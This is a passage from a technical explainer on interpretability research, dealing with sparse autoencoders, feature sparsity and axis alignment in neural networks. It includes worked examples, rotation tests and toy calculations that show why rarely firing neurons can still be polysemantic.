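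Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may get worse if there are very many more features than dimensions, because sums of a few features then begin to look Gaussian. We can use the measures to detect sparsity in small models with some confidence, but a poor score for a large model, where the method would matter most, wouldn't show that its features are dense.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

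Until recently, most researchers treated L0 as a matter of preference. With a lower L0, fewer latents are active and the reconstruction is worse, and papers compared SAEs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that L0 can have a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 than this learns the wrong features.

The researchers generated activity from features they had chosen themselves, so they could compare every latent with the true features. The smallest test had 5 features, with 2 present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then initialized a second SAE with the correct directions and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component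 of the common one. When the common feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents picked up a negative component of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

A small calculation shows why this improves the reconstruction. Suppose features A and B have directions at right angles, each has value 1 when present, and 80% of the inputs with A also contain B. Only one latent may fire, so the SAE uses the one for A. Leaving out the constants b and c, if the latent's direction is exactly A, the SAE misses B on 80% of these inputs, and the average squared error is 0.8. If the direction is A + 0.8B, the error is 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it is absent, which averages to 0.16. The mixed direction gives a much lower error, although it corresponds to no feature.

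Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same in a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With L0 at 18, it learned some mixtures of features but also many correct directions, and with L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture. But the SAE with L0 at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0, so the usual plots would have led researchers to reject the correct SAE.

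An SAE whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong features, whereas one whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the right ones. If the right L0 is uncertain, it seems safer to start too high than too low.

Nobody knows the correct L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features point in more similar directions. The researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions line up, over all pairs of columns in D. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

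They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known property of a text. Many SAEs published by other researchers use an L0 below 100, which is too low on this evidence.

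An L0 of 200 means that about 0.6% of the latents are active. This is the closest thing to an estimate of feature sparsity in these models, but it is rough. For Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the similarity to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents appeared to fire too often and others too rarely, so one setting may not suit every latent. The estimate also comes from an SAE of a particular size, and a larger SAE might divide the same activity among more latents.

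These artificial features were few, and their directions didn't overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a harder test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common features are present on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%, and inputs contain 34 features on average. Some features occur only with others, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog", and some never occur together.

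None of the five kinds of SAE tested, with L0 between 15 and 45, recovered the features perfectly, even at settings close to 34. Raising L0 made latents active on more of the inputs where their features were present, but also on more inputs where they were absent. Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well the latents matched the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activity alone, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activity poorly.

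Some of the failure was probably unavoidable, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The researchers chose this size because they considered SAEs for language models always too small too. But the data was otherwise ideal for an SAE, since every feature had a fixed direction and the features' contributions added up. If latents are unreliable even on this data, their frequencies in a real model can't be assumed to match the frequencies of the model's features.

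### Finding sparsity or imposing it

An SAE has a low L0 (few active latents per input) because it is trained to. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has at most 32 active latents on any data, including pure noise. The researcher doesn't choose how well those latents reconstruct the activity, so any evidence of sparse features has to come from comparing the reconstruction with that of a suitable control.

The data also seems to constrain how sparse an SAE's activations are. Dense latents remain even when training discourages them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the artificial data with 11 features present, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties. If the penalty alone determined L0, it should have fallen steadily as the penalty rose.

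The simplest control is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the real data. Deng and colleagues compared word embeddings with such noise and found that the embeddings were clearly sparser. Heap and colleagues made a similar comparison with artificial data. At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs needed much less activity for data built from sparse features than for the noise.

They then passed both datasets through a small network with random weights and trained SAEs on its output. Most of the difference disappeared, and the output looked rather sparse whether or not the input had been built from sparse features. This supports the sceptic. Since a few random layers can make noise look sparse, looking sparser than raw noise is weak evidence that a network's deeper layers have sparse features.

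Heap and colleagues also replaced the weights of whole language models with random numbers, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the original and randomised versions. To score a latent, they had a language model describe what the latent responds to, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. In the largest model, the scores for the original and randomised versions overlapped. The reconstruction measures were often similar too.

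A random network doesn't work as a control without sparsity, because its input is still real text, in which most words are rare. If the activity is h = Wx and the next layer multiplies it by a random matrix M, the result is (MW)x. This changes the features' directions but not x, so the features are exactly as sparse as before. An SAE that finds sparse latents for single words in a random network may well be correct about them.

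A better control for sparsity keeps the trained weights and replaces the text. Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent representation. The descriptions then predicted the latents hardly better than chance, and with the same k the SAEs often reconstructed the activity much worse. So 32 latents are not enough to reconstruct every kind of activity a trained transformer produces, and their success on real text depends on structure in the text.

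We can't tell from the randomised models whether the sparse features come from learning or from the text. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each latent and found one difference between the randomised and trained models. Most latents in the randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range. That range grew in later layers, as we would expect if the network had learned more abstract features.

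Another control leaves the network unchanged and restricts the SAE. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points, and that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Nearly arbitrary directions can therefore produce latents that are sparse and score well. For such an SAE, the number of active latents is the number of its own directions it needs to approximate the activity. This may be quite different from the number of features present.

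## Axis-aligned features: a variable coincides with a unit

A feature is axis-aligned if a single unit carries it, as unit 1 carries French in the three-unit layer. A rare feature may be carried by one unit or by a thousand. Elhage and colleagues extend the definition to a whole representation, which they call basis-aligned if every column of W is one-hot (all entries but one are zero) and partially basis-aligned if every column has only a few non-zero entries.

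They don't say how many entries count as few, and trained weights are seldom exactly zero, so a strict count would rarely find an aligned feature. A graded measure avoids both problems. For a column with weights w₁ to wₘ, calculate

(Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴

If k of the weights have the same size w and the rest are zero, this comes to (kw²)²/(kw⁴) = k. The measure is therefore 1 when a single unit carries the feature and m when all m units carry it equally. In between, it gives an effective number of units:

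| Feature direction over ten units | Non-zero weights | Effective units |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of 1, nine of 0.1 | 10 | 1.19 |
| One of 1, nine of 0.5 | 10 | 6.76 |
| Ten of 1 | 10 | 10 |

Physicists know this quantity as the participation ratio. It is also m times the Treves–Rolls measure, with squared weights in place of firing rates.

For a direction chosen at random, the effective number of units is about m/3 rather than m. This is because its entries behave like draws from a normal distribution, for which the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square. In a layer of 900 units, a feature with no preference for any axis would score around 300.

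The measure also depends on the scale of each unit. If we multiply the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. But if we do this to unit 1, the chess direction changes from (1, 1, 0) to (10, 1, 0), and its score falls from 2 to 1.02. To compare features fairly, we need to put the units on a common scale, for instance by dividing each unit's weights by the typical size of its activity.

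### Columns and rows

As the three-unit layer showed, a feature can have a single unit without that unit having a single feature. All four combinations are possible:

| Layer | French | Chess | One unit per feature? | One feature per unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Shared unit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | No |
| Duplicated units | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | No | Yes |
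| Mixed units | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | No | No |

Elhage and colleagues present alignment as the strictest of four properties. The third is the absence of superposition, which they define as WᵀW being invertible. If it is invertible, no column of W is a linear combination of the others, so two features can't lie on the same axis. Features that are also aligned therefore each have their own unit. Someone who shows only that features are aligned can't assume this, because without the third property two features could share a unit.

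Duplicated units occur in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of three features with six neurons. It learned to use |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which gives each feature two neurons of its own, one for positive values and one for negative values.

Claims about columns are much easier to test than claims about rows. A researcher can find out how many units carry a known feature by checking every unit in the layer. Showing that a unit carries only one feature would require checking every feature, and nobody has a complete list. Testing a few features can therefore show that a unit is polysemantic but not that it is monosemantic.

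### Rotating two features by 45 degrees

Start with French on unit 1 and chess on unit 2, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = 0.71(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = 0.71(x₁ + x₂)

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2.

| Features present | Activity before | Activity after |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Chess | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

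Each unit now responds to both features, so the effective number of units per feature has risen from 1 to 2. The two feature directions are still at right angles, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can recover x₁ as 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and x₂ as 0.71(h₂ − h₁).

Shi and colleagues use this example to distinguish polysemantic units from superposition. Their definition of superposition requires feature directions with nonzero inner products. A rotation changes which units respond to a feature but leaves every inner product unchanged, so the rotated layer is not in superposition, no matter how many features each unit responds to.

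Counting non-zero entries overstates how much smaller rotations reduce alignment. After a rotation of 10 degrees, each direction has two non-zero entries but only 1.06 effective units. After a rotation of 30 degrees, it has 1.6 effective units.

### Why the question needs a privileged basis

Without a nonlinearity, the layer's axes are as arbitrary as those of a word embedding. The original and rotated versions are equally correct, so we can't say whether the features are really aligned with the axes.

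The two versions behave differently when each unit has a ReLU. If the chess feature is present at strength 2 and French is absent, the rotated layer gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1.41). French and chess together, each at strength 1, also give (0, 1.41), so later layers can't distinguish the two inputs. On the original axes, the inputs give (0, 2) and (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

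A network can avoid this collision without aligning its features with units. If we add a constant of 2 to each unit before the ReLU, −1.41 becomes 0.59, and the ReLU no longer removes it. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model did this whenever they gave its hidden neurons adjustable constants. Training made the constants positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. Such a layer nominally has a privileged basis, but there is little pressure for its features to align with it.

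Even without these constants, the features in their model did not always align with neurons. They trained a network with ten features and five ReLU neurons 1,000 times at each level of feature sparsity and kept the best result. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, each neuron represented one feature. When each was present on at most 4%, every feature used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the privileged basis alone can't have determined whether features aligned.

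### The rotation test in image networks

If units have no special status, a random rotation should produce new "units" that are just as easy to interpret as the old ones. Earlier researchers had reported this result for image networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim on AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognise types of scene.

"Network Dissection" labelled units automatically, using a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, the method compared the image regions where the unit's activity was in its top 0.5% with the regions marked for each concept. The score was the area where the two overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. A unit counted as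 a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused drops that grew with the size of the rotation. The rotated layer contains the same information, so if the next layer reversed the rotation, the network would classify every image as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, repeated the full rotation on two more AlexNets trained on other image collections and again found a significant drop.

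The experiment is good evidence that AlexNet's axes are special, but it compares them with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Randomly rotating 256 units spreads a single unit's feature across about 86 effective units. More carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than the units do.

The test also doesn't check whether a unit responds to only one concept. Bau and colleagues note that a unit may detect several, but they keep only the label with the highest score. The threshold also keeps only the strongest activity, and weaker responses may have other causes. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues saw many neurons with a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so the strongest responses came almost entirely from the feature with the large weight.

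Similar rotation tests on later image networks gave a different result. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that in ConvNeXt and inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50, the percentage of interpretable units tended to rise as the rotation moved away from the original axes. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. Ten rotated units that all detect "sky" count as ten interpretable units but add only one to a count of different concepts. Still, the result for AlexNet doesn't seem to carry over to image networks in general.

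### Axes that the optimiser creates

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. A component this large in an arbitrary direction would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, so these measurements contradict the theoretical prediction that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 somewhere in a batch of 131,072 tokens. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also calculated the kurtosis of the entries in each activity vector. If every feature had a random direction, the entries would follow a normal distribution and the kurtosis would be 3. The measured values were far higher, and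 a random rotation brought them down to almost exactly 3.

When the entries of the activity vector average zero, their kurtosis is m divided by the effective number of units, calculated from the activity vector instead of a feature direction. A kurtosis of 3 in this model therefore means about 427 effective coordinates. A higher kurtosis means the activity is concentrated in fewer coordinates.

The three researchers ruled out two possible causes of the high kurtosis. LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, treats the axes slightly differently from other directions, but the high kurtosis remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions the same. Limited numerical precision could also favour the axes, but rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

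They then trained new models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3. When all the layers used the same rotation, the large values reappeared in the layers' own coordinates. When each read and write had a different rotation, only slight traces of the large values remained. They therefore seem to build up when many layers share one set of axes.

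The remaining cause they suspected was Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if we rotate the axes, the step rotates with them. Adam divides each entry of the step by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees first, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83), which Adam also turns into (1, 1). Rotating this back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the step Adam took without the rotation.

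Later experiments support this explanation. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a model with 12 million parameters that develops outlier coordinates under Adam but has no privileged basis in its residual stream under plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a variant of Adam that nearly eliminates the outliers by rotating the gradients before estimating their sizes. *S2D* (2026) cites work in which the kurtosis of models trained with Adam exceeded that of a normal distribution by more than 100. That would leave fewer than 13 effective coordinates in a vector of 1,280 entries.

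An architecture without a privileged basis can therefore acquire one in training. But a coordinate with very large values does not necessarily represent anything specific. The rotated models had no such coordinates and performed equally well, so the alignment seems to be a side effect of training that the models don't need.

### Neurons in the visual cortex

Some standard methods in neuroscience can't detect alignment. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that several of them compare the geometry of whole populations and disregard the tuning of individual neurons. Representational similarity analysis, for example, compares two systems by how far apart their responses to different stimuli are. Rotating a population's responses doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them, so a population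 with one feature per neuron gets the same score as its rotated version.

Some neurons in the brain respond selectively to faces, places or food. These categories may have their own axes because they matter to humans. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* questions this explanation because artificial networks also contain class-selective units, although no category has any biological importance for them. It tests an alternative explanation, that aligned axes improve performance when a network applies a nonlinearity to each unit.

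Other neurons have a preferred axis without a single preferred stimulus. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, that respond to a wide range of images. Each cell responds most to one kind of image and least to another, and its response changes gradually and roughly linearly between the two. Such a cell resembles unit 2 of the three-unit layer, whose value before the ReLU was chess minus question. We can describe it as carrying either two features with opposite signs or one variable with two ends, and its responses to these images fit both descriptions.

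### Small circuits in a language model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for studying individual neurons in language models. They define a circuit as a small set of units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. They compared circuits found at two places in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The first is the MLP activations, which are the values of the neurons after the nonlinearity, so their axes are privileged. The second is the MLP output, which the layer writes to the residual stream after multiplying those activations by another matrix.

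Their main task was subject–verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents" or "The parent", and has to prefer "are" or "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, and for each one the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. The procedure works like this:

1. Measure how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, as the difference between its scores for the two verbs.
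2. Estimate each unit's contribution to that preference. The estimate multiplies the change in the unit's value between the two sentences by the effect of a small change in that value on the preference.
3. Keep the k units with the largest contributions and fix all the others at their average values.
4. Test how much of the preference remains.

The test in the last step has two parts. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives with only the circuit running:

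(circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Here "nothing" is the preference when every unit is fixed at its average. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 4.8 for the circuit and 1 for "nothing", faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. Completeness applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit's units fixed at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

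At similar scores, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating contributions, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of activations were also much smaller than circuits of outputs.

The comparison is close to a rotation test that the network carries out on itself. A single active neuron adds its outgoing weights to the residual stream, and these usually touch nearly all of its 4,096 coordinates. One unit in the activations therefore becomes thousands of units in the output. Arora and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to the privileged basis of the activations. (The match with a rotation isn't exact, because the output has fewer dimensions than the activations.)

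The sentences in each pair differ in grammatical number, so the experiment measures how many units carry the information needed for agreement, which is a question about columns. It doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. Suppose a neuron's value is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is "the subject is plural" and x₂ is "the text is about chemistry". No benchmark sentence is about chemistry, so x₂ is always 0 and the neuron behaves exactly like a pure plural neuron. It would be in the circuit whatever else activates it in other texts.

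Some neurons in the circuits seem to be mixed. Arora and colleagues looked up automatically written descriptions of the neurons in a larger circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Each neuron has one description for its positive values and another for its negative values. For one of the most important neurons at the subject noun, the positive description is about chemical production and the negative one is about French words such as "pourrait" and "va". Other neurons have more closely related descriptions. One responds positively to the English "it" and negatively to various Russian words, many of them singular nouns and pronouns.

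A neuron can be important for a task without having a meaning specific to that task. In later experiments, Arora and colleagues found 12 always-active neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons seemed to provide no useful information about any particular task.

The best evidence for a neuron with a clear role comes from 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron's description says that it responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of the questions, changing only this neuron's value made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital, so the neuron has a consistent causal role across many questions. But such clear neurons are a selected minority even within one circuit. The full circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons,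 and the researchers selected 23 of them for their particularly meaningful descriptions.

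## The eight combinations of the three properties

Sparse activity is a property of h, sparse features are a property of x, and alignment is a property of W. Although W and x together determine h, knowing whether two of these properties hold doesn't tell us whether the third does. A few small invented layers show this.

Each layer in the table computes h = ReLU(Wx). The weights and feature values are never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, but it still gives the axes a special status. Features that aren't always present occur independently. Activity counts as sparse if fewer than 5% of the units are active on average and as dense if more than 50% are, and the same limits apply to the features. In the layers marked as aligned, every feature is represented by a single unit, while no feature is in the other layers.

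| Sparse activity | Sparse features | Aligned | Layer | Units active | Features present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 features, one unit each | 2% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 10,000 features, each driving 3 random units out of 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 200 features sharing 4 units, 50 to a unit | 64% | 2% |
| No | Yes | No | 10,000 features, each driving 300 random units out of 1,000 | 78% | 0.05% |
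| Yes | No | Yes | 10 features with one unit each, and 990 idle units | 1% | 100% |
| Yes | No | No | 2 features mixed across 2 units, and 98 idle units | 2% | 100% |
| No | No | Yes | 100 features, one unit each | 100% | 100% |
| No | No | No | 100 features, each driving all 100 units with random weights | 100% | 100% |

### Rare features that share units

When features are rare, a unit's activity depends on how many of them drive it. Suppose r features drive a unit and each is present with probability p. The unit is silent only when all r are absent, so it is active on a fraction

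1 − (1 − p)ʳ

of inputs. If each of 100 features has its own unit and is present 2% of the time, then r = 1 and each unit is active on 2% of inputs. An average input contains two features and activates two units, so all three properties hold.

Suppose instead that a layer has 1,000 units and each of 10,000 features activates three of them, chosen at random. Each unit then responds to about 30 features. If each feature is present on 0.05% of inputs, an average input contains five features, which would activate 15 units if they never shared one. Allowing for overlap, the formula gives 1 − 0.9995³⁰, or 1.49% of the layer, which is 14.9 units. Activity and features are both sparse, but the features are not axis-aligned, because each is spread over three units and each unit responds to many features.

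*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found codes of this kind in small networks trained on logical formulas. In its simplest example, neurons 4 and 10 both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are 1. The feature "x₃ and x₆" therefore activates that pair of neurons. Other features activate other small sets of neurons, and the sets can overlap.

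Sharing units between features can also make activity dense while the features stay sparse and aligned. If 200 features are each present in 2% of inputs, an input contains four of them on average. If the 200 features are divided evenly among four units, 50 to a unit, each unit is active on 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ of inputs, or about 64%. A unit shared by 35 such features is already active on more than half of inputs.

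It is debatable whether such a layer represents 200 features at all. If all the weights are 1, a unit's value is the number of its 50 features that are present. When the value is 2, each of the 50 is equally likely to be one of the two present, so the best estimate for each is 2/50. These estimates account for only 2% of a feature's variance, and no decoder can do better. Shi and colleagues would therefore not call this superposition, because their definition requires that a decoder can recover the features. It is superposition by Elhage and colleagues' definition, because features on the same unit have identical columns.

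Information from elsewhere in the network can make a shared unit useful. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical set of 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text don't occur together, and the network may already represent which kind the input is. Later layers can then determine which feature activated the neuron, although each feature still has only one neuron. The four-unit layer would need much more outside information, since any of 50 features could have activated a given unit.

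We can remove both sparse activity and alignment from the layer of 1,000 units by letting each feature drive 300 units instead of three. Each unit then responds to about 3,000 features and is active on 78% of inputs, although the features are as rare as before.

A later layer can still read these features when activity is dense. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study layers without a ReLU on the hidden units, including some whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. With such weights, a single present feature makes practically every unit non-zero. They prove that a simple decoder, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), can still identify exactly which features are present, with high probability over the choice of weights. The proof requires the number of present features to be at most a constant times √(m / log n), where m is the number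 of units and n the total number of features.

### Features that are always present

The easiest way to combine dense features with sparse activity is to add idle units. For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 units and ten features that are always present, each represented by its own unit. Only 1% of the units are active, because the other 990 never fire.

For an example without alignment, let the two features be a person's position in a room, measured as the distance u from the west wall and the distance v from the south wall. Away from the walls, neither is ever zero. Give the layer two working units and 98 idle ones:

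h₁ = u + v

h₂ = u + 2v

The next layer can recover v as h₂ − h₁ and u as 2h₁ − h₂, so the code loses no information. Each feature drives both working units, and only 2% of the layer is active.

One could fairly object that idle units shouldn't count as part of the layer, but position can also have a sparse code that uses every unit. A room of 10 by 10 metres can be divided into 400 squares, each half a metre wide, with one unit per square that fires only when the person is in it. Only one unit in 400 (0.25%) is active at any moment, but u and v always have values, and no single unit represents either of them.

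This code is not linear in u and v. If u had a direction, each step east would add the same vector to the activity, so the activity in the middle of three neighbouring squares would be the average of the activity in the outer two. It is not, because the middle square has its own unit, which is silent in the outer two. W therefore has no column for u whose non-zero entries we could count, so the table uses the example with idle units.

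A linear readout can still recover the position. If we multiply each unit's value by the distance from the west wall to the centre of its square and add the results, we get u to within 25 centimetres. Researchers often look for a variable by training a linear probe, which predicts it from a weighted sum of the units. A probe would succeed here even though the layer does not encode position linearly.

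### The same units with another list of features

As with position in a text, we can replace the two variables with many rare features, in this case 400, such as "the person is in square 17". Each feature has its own unit and, if the person spends equal time in every square, is present 0.25% of the time. With these features, the code is linear and has all three properties, although its activity hasn't changed.

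Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised. With four colours and four shapes, three of the codes look like this:

| Code | Units | Units active | Features | Features present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit for each coloured shape | 16 | 1 | Coloured shapes | 1 of 16 |
| A unit for each colour and each shape | 8 | 2 | Colours and shapes | 2 of 8 |
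| A binary pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | 2 on average | Coloured shapes | 1 of 16 |

In the 16-unit code, a linear probe can detect red by adding up the activations of the four units for red shapes. Olah argues that the code still shouldn't be understood as having a "red" feature. The algebra supports his argument, because changing a red circle to blue affects different units from changing a red square to blue. No fixed direction can therefore represent the change of colour, just as none could represent a step east.

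The four-unit code can distinguish 16 objects because four binary units have 16 patterns. Most of these patterns have two or more active units, so most of the objects are not axis-aligned. The code also depends on showing one object at a time, because adding the patterns 0011 and 0100 gives 0111, which is the pattern for a third object. The eight-unit code doesn't have this problem with a colour and a shape, since any colour can be combined with any shape. Olah sees the two codes as competing ways to use the available patterns, which a layer can either reserve for combinations of features or use to represent additional features that rarely or never occur together.

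### Which inferences hold

Suppose every unit carries exactly one feature and that feature is aligned. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls computation with such a one-to-one match monosemantic. If we number the features to match their units, then

hᵢ = wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is a positive weight. Unit i is active exactly when feature i is present, and there are as many units as features. The fraction of active units therefore equals the fraction of present features on every input, and we can infer either kind of sparsity from the other.

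The equality assumes that the layer adds no constant before the ReLU. Suppose 100 features are always present, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each has a unit that computes ReLU(xᵢ − 0.95). Only 5% of the units are active on average, although every feature is present. A positive constant would make every unit active, however rare its feature is.

A weaker inference survives without the one-to-one match. If no feature drives more than s units, each present feature can activate at most s of them. With n features and m units, and still no constant, this gives

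fraction of units active ≤ s × (n/m) × fraction of features present

For the 10,000 features that drive three units each, the limit is 3 × 10 × 0.05% = 1.5%, very close to the actual figure. For the 200 features that share four units, it is 1 × 50 × 2% = 100%, which allows any level of activity. Sparse features therefore guarantee sparse activity if each feature drives few units and the features don't greatly outnumber the units. Sparse activity doesn't guarantee sparse features, because a small fraction of active units can carry any number of features.

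Even without sparsity, if a layer has more features than units and every feature drives at least one unit, some unit must respond to more than one feature. Units can also be polysemantic when features don't outnumber them. For example, the units for u + v and u + 2v are polysemantic with only two features between them. Having more features than units doesn't imply that the features are unaligned, because the 200 features on four units are all aligned.

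Without the one-to-one match, no two of the three properties imply the third:

| What we know | What doesn't follow | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, aligned | Sparse activity | 200 features sharing four units |
| Sparse activity, aligned | Sparse features | 10 features that are always present, and 990 idle units |
| Sparse activity, sparse features | Alignment | 10,000 features driving three random units each |

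These three layers also show that none of the properties by itself implies either of the others. For instance, the layer with 990 idle units has sparse activity but not sparse features, and the four-unit layer has aligned features but not sparse activity.

The sparsity of features is a poor predictor of whether they are axis-aligned. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, common features had their own neurons and rare features shared neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports the opposite trend in its own networks, where neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common.

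## Why units that fire rarely can still have several meanings

Suppose a unit responds to ten unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of inputs. If the features occur independently, the unit fires on

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.995%

of inputs. It is silent more than 99% of the time and still has ten meanings. If each feature is instead present on one input in a million, 10,000 of them can drive the same unit, and it will still fire on only about 1% of inputs.

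Rare firing does make a unit more informative. When the unit with ten features fires, the chance that a particular one of them is present rises from 0.1% to about 10%. If 1,000 such features drove the unit, it would fire on 63% of inputs, and the chance that a particular feature was present when it fired would be only 0.16%. A low firing rate therefore limits how many features of a given frequency can share a unit, but the limit can be far above one.

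This arithmetic shows only that such units are possible, but real networks contain units that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also explains why training can produce such neurons even when activity is as sparse as possible.

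### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues hoped to build language models without superposition by making neuron activity very sparse. They went as far as one-hot activity, where only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

(Two features on the same neuron would still be superposed by Elhage and colleagues' definition. Bricken and colleagues use the word for a layer that gives each feature its own combination of neurons, which one-hot activity rules out when features outnumber neurons.)

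They explain the result with a very small model, which rests on five premises:

1. The layer has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't.
2. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D.
3. A different token follows each feature, and the model has to predict it.
4. The model gives one set of probabilities for the next token when the neuron fires and another when it is silent.
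5. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

Suppose the neuron fires only for A. The model is then certain of the next token on a quarter of the inputs, where its loss is zero. On the rest it can do no better than give B, C and D a third each, for a loss of ln 3. The average is

(3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two possibilities left. It gives each a half, and the loss is

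ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The loss is lower with the mixed neuron, although the model is now never certain of anything. (If the neuron never fires, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.)

The same calculation works for any number of features. If there are n of them and the neuron fires for j, the loss is

ln n − H(j/n), where H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

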